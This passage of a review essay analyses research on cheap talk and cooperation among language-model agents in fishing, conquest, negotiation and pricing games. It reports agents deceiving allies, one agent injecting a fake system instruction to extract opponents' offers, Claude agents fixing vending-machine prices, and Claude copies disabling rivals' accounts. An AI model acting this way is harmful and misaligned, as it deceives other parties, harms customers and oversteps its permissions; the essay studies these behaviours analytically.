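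Another experiment by Piatti and colleagues fits this explanation. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which lengthened survival by four months on average. They presented this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, confirmed the benefit but attributed most of it to the number in the sentence. A useful test would be to give agents the number but forbid them to talk. If they did as well as agents that talk, that would mean the discussions had mainly been helping agents calculate the number.

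Cooperation was also vulnerable to selfish agents, as it was in the experiments with planted liars. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months and then added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%. Unlike a scripted liar, however, the newcomer was a language model and could be persuaded. In one run, it took a large catch at first but reduced it after the group discussed the matter.

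The 2024 scores are now mostly of historical interest. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results and found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues got a sustainable outcome from a model with only 14 billion parameters. But neither abstract mentions repeating the comparison with and without discussion, which matters most for judging the effect of talk.

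### Deals in a game of conquest

Unlike the fishers, who can all do well together, only one player can win in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a game modelled on the board game Risk. Four players compete on a map of 12 territories, each with a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. They might agree not to attack each other, or one might promise to send troops to the other, but no rule enforces these agreements.

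In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, and made alliances with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it, renewed the alliance and accepted Blue's help. Yellow won by betraying Blue on turn 17.

The AI players came from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. The researchers also had 40 people play 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and ran matching games with only AI players. On average, the AI players kept 70.2% of their agreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest, kept 77.7%, and people kept 65.4%. The abstract's claim that people were significantly less reliable than the models holds only for the comparison with Gemini. The difference between people and the average AI player could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

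These rates are higher than many in the matrix games, where some models broke nearly all their announcements, but they measure something different. A player can keep a promise not to attack a neighbour simply because she had no plans to attack him, whereas keeping a promise to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma always earns fewer points than breaking it.

An agent can also keep a pact with an ally while hiding its goal from that ally. Gemini kept more of its agreements than the average AI player, but judging by the reasons it wrote down privately, it sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with an average of 20.2%. Unlike Taylor and Bergen's definition, this measure of deception relies on the agent's stated reasons.

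To find out what negotiating contributes, the researchers changed one player's instructions or options and compared how often it won:

| Change to one player | Games won | p-value | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | – | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 | – |
| Told to deal with one opponent only | 16.7% | 0.10 | 77.0% |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% | 0.024 | – |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% | 0.041 | – |
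| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 | 62.2% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the freedom to form and break alliances is critical. The evidence is suggestive, but none of the five p-values stays below 0.05 when multiplied by five to allow for five tests. The "no negotiation" row compares a player who can talk with one who is excluded while the others keep talking, not a game with talk and a game without it. The excluded player may lose just because its opponents make deals against it. Only one player can win, so talk can't raise everyone's chances of winning, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma it can raise everyone's payoff.

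Players in this game are still tempted to break promises and can still punish those who do, but they lack the public record that helps punishment work. They see only the actions they take or suffer directly, so if Yellow attacks Green after promising peace, Blue may never find out. This could be why the player told to deceive did well. It still kept 62.2% of its agreements, which may have been enough for opponents to go on trusting it. The player told to deal with only one opponent kept more of its agreements than before, which fits the theory that repeated dealings with the same partner encourage honesty.

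The prompt may have influenced these rates too. It called the negotiation tool "Collude" and described deals as flexible and non-binding. An agent could reasonably take that as permission to break deals.

### Bargaining for a deal that sticks

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested how agents talk before they reach a deal. Its 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for agents that conducted 180,098 negotiations over matters such as the price of a chair or the terms of a lease. PNAS published the study in 2026 (MIT Sloan, 2026).

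An agreement in this competition is in effect binding, because the terms determine each agent's score and there is no later stage in which a buyer could refuse to pay. The competition therefore doesn't test whether agents keep promises. Agents still use cheap talk before they agree, mostly about hidden facts. For example, a buyer who can afford $120 for a chair might write that she can't go above $90.

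Vaccaro and colleagues had another language model rate each agent's instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and pressing one's own interests). Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more than cold ones because they reached more deals. In negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warm agents earned fewer points in the rental and employment scenarios, where agents negotiated several terms. Dominant agents got better terms but were less likely to reach a deal.

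The study compares this with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which "nice" strategies did well. But Axelrod called a strategy nice if it was never the first to defect, whatever its tone, and a warm negotiator may still hide its limits. The bargaining looks to me more like Snowdrift. Each side would like the other to give way, but a poor deal is better than none, so two stubborn agents do worst. An agent therefore does better by conceding even when the other side takes advantage of it, which isn't true in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

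The participants also chose how warm to make their agents, so the warm ones may have differed in other ways. According to the account in GlobeNewswire (2026), an agent called "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well at both. An agent told to use ruthless tactics often failed to get a deal because the other agents walked away.

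One successful agent sent its opponents a message that looked like an instruction from the system. It asked them to list their offers, including their best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. In the theory of cheap talk, a message works by changing what the listener believes. This one worked because it looked like part of the listener's own instructions, so an agent could fall for it without deciding to trust the sender. The small games barely allow this tactic, and experiments with one-word messages can't detect whether agents are vulnerable to it.

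Good results in a negotiation don't prove that the agents needed to talk. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* (Garcia et al., 2025) re-examined a different benchmark, in which several agents negotiate on behalf of interested parties. In many scenarios, a single agent did about as well as agents that negotiated.

### When cooperation harms others

Cooperation between players can come at someone else's expense, though it has mostly looked like the better outcome so far. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, the suspects cooperate with each other at the prosecutor's expense, and payoff tables usually leave out people in the prosecutor's position.

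Competing sellers are a practical case. Suppose two coffee machines stand side by side, a cup costs $1 to make, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever machine is cheaper, dividing equally if the prices are the same. Each seller can charge $3 or $2.50:

| Own price | Other charges $3 | Other charges $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 (cooperate) | $100 | $0 |
| $2.50 (defect) | $150 | $75 |

These daily profits form a Prisoner's Dilemma. By the grim-strategy formula, the sellers can sustain the high price if the continuation probability is at least 50/75, or two thirds. Neighbouring machines would easily meet this condition. Cooperation earns each seller $25 more a day, and customers pay $50 more in total for the same coffee. If the higher price also drives some customers away, the customers lose more than the sellers gain. A promise to charge $3 is still cheap talk, but here the customers are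 better off if the sellers break it.

Language-model agents have made such agreements. Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a test by the company Andon Labs, in which each agent ran a vending machine at the same location. Claude formed a cartel, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Claude wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" This behaviour is consistent with the agents' instructions to maximise profits.

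An episode like this shows that agents can use messages to fix prices, but not how much the messages raise those prices. The earlier Q-learners sometimes cooperated without any channel or memory, so sellers might also keep prices high without writing to each other. Controlled comparisons of language-model sellers with and without messages seem to be lacking. They would need to measure what customers pay as well as what sellers earn.

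Anthropic has also studied harmful interactions between agents. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that agents will soon interact with each other much more often, in settings such as shared codebases and markets. Knudsen's *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (2026), a Norwegian news report on the experiments, sums up the results in its headline as price coordination and sabotage.

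A passage quoted in skybrian-links' *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite one shared program. Each was told to use a different programming language, and none was told about the others. The agents took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction, and the conflict escalated until some disabled rivals' accounts. Their instructions were incompatible, and they came into conflict even though copies of one model might be expected to cooperate because they reason alike.

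Talking can't fully solve this problem. If the program ends up in one language, at least two of the three users don't get what they asked for, even if their agents agree on the choice. The title of a commentary on the experiments, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), refers to this gap between agreement among agents and success for their users. The gap can't appear in a small matrix game, because experimenters record only the agent's points.

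Communication can also make a group of agents better at a harmful task. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, agents used methods that other agents had posted on a message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. How much communication helps probably varies by task. In an Anthropic comparison that the foundation also describes, a coordinated group of agents found about as many security flaws as agents that each searched a separate part of the code, when both processed the same amount of text.

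More cooperation between agents is therefore desirable only if its benefits outweigh the harm to anyone outside the group. Restraint in GovSim preserves a resource for all five fishers, but the alliance between Yellow and Blue was bad for Green, and an agreement between sellers is bad for their customers. A contract that penalises defectors would stabilise a cartel as well as a fishery, and so would training models to keep their word to other agents. A sensible test would put the same model in both situations and check whether it limits its catch with the fishers but refuses to fix prices with the sellers. A model that cooperated in both would have a higher cooperation rate than one that refused to fix prices, even though it would harm customers.
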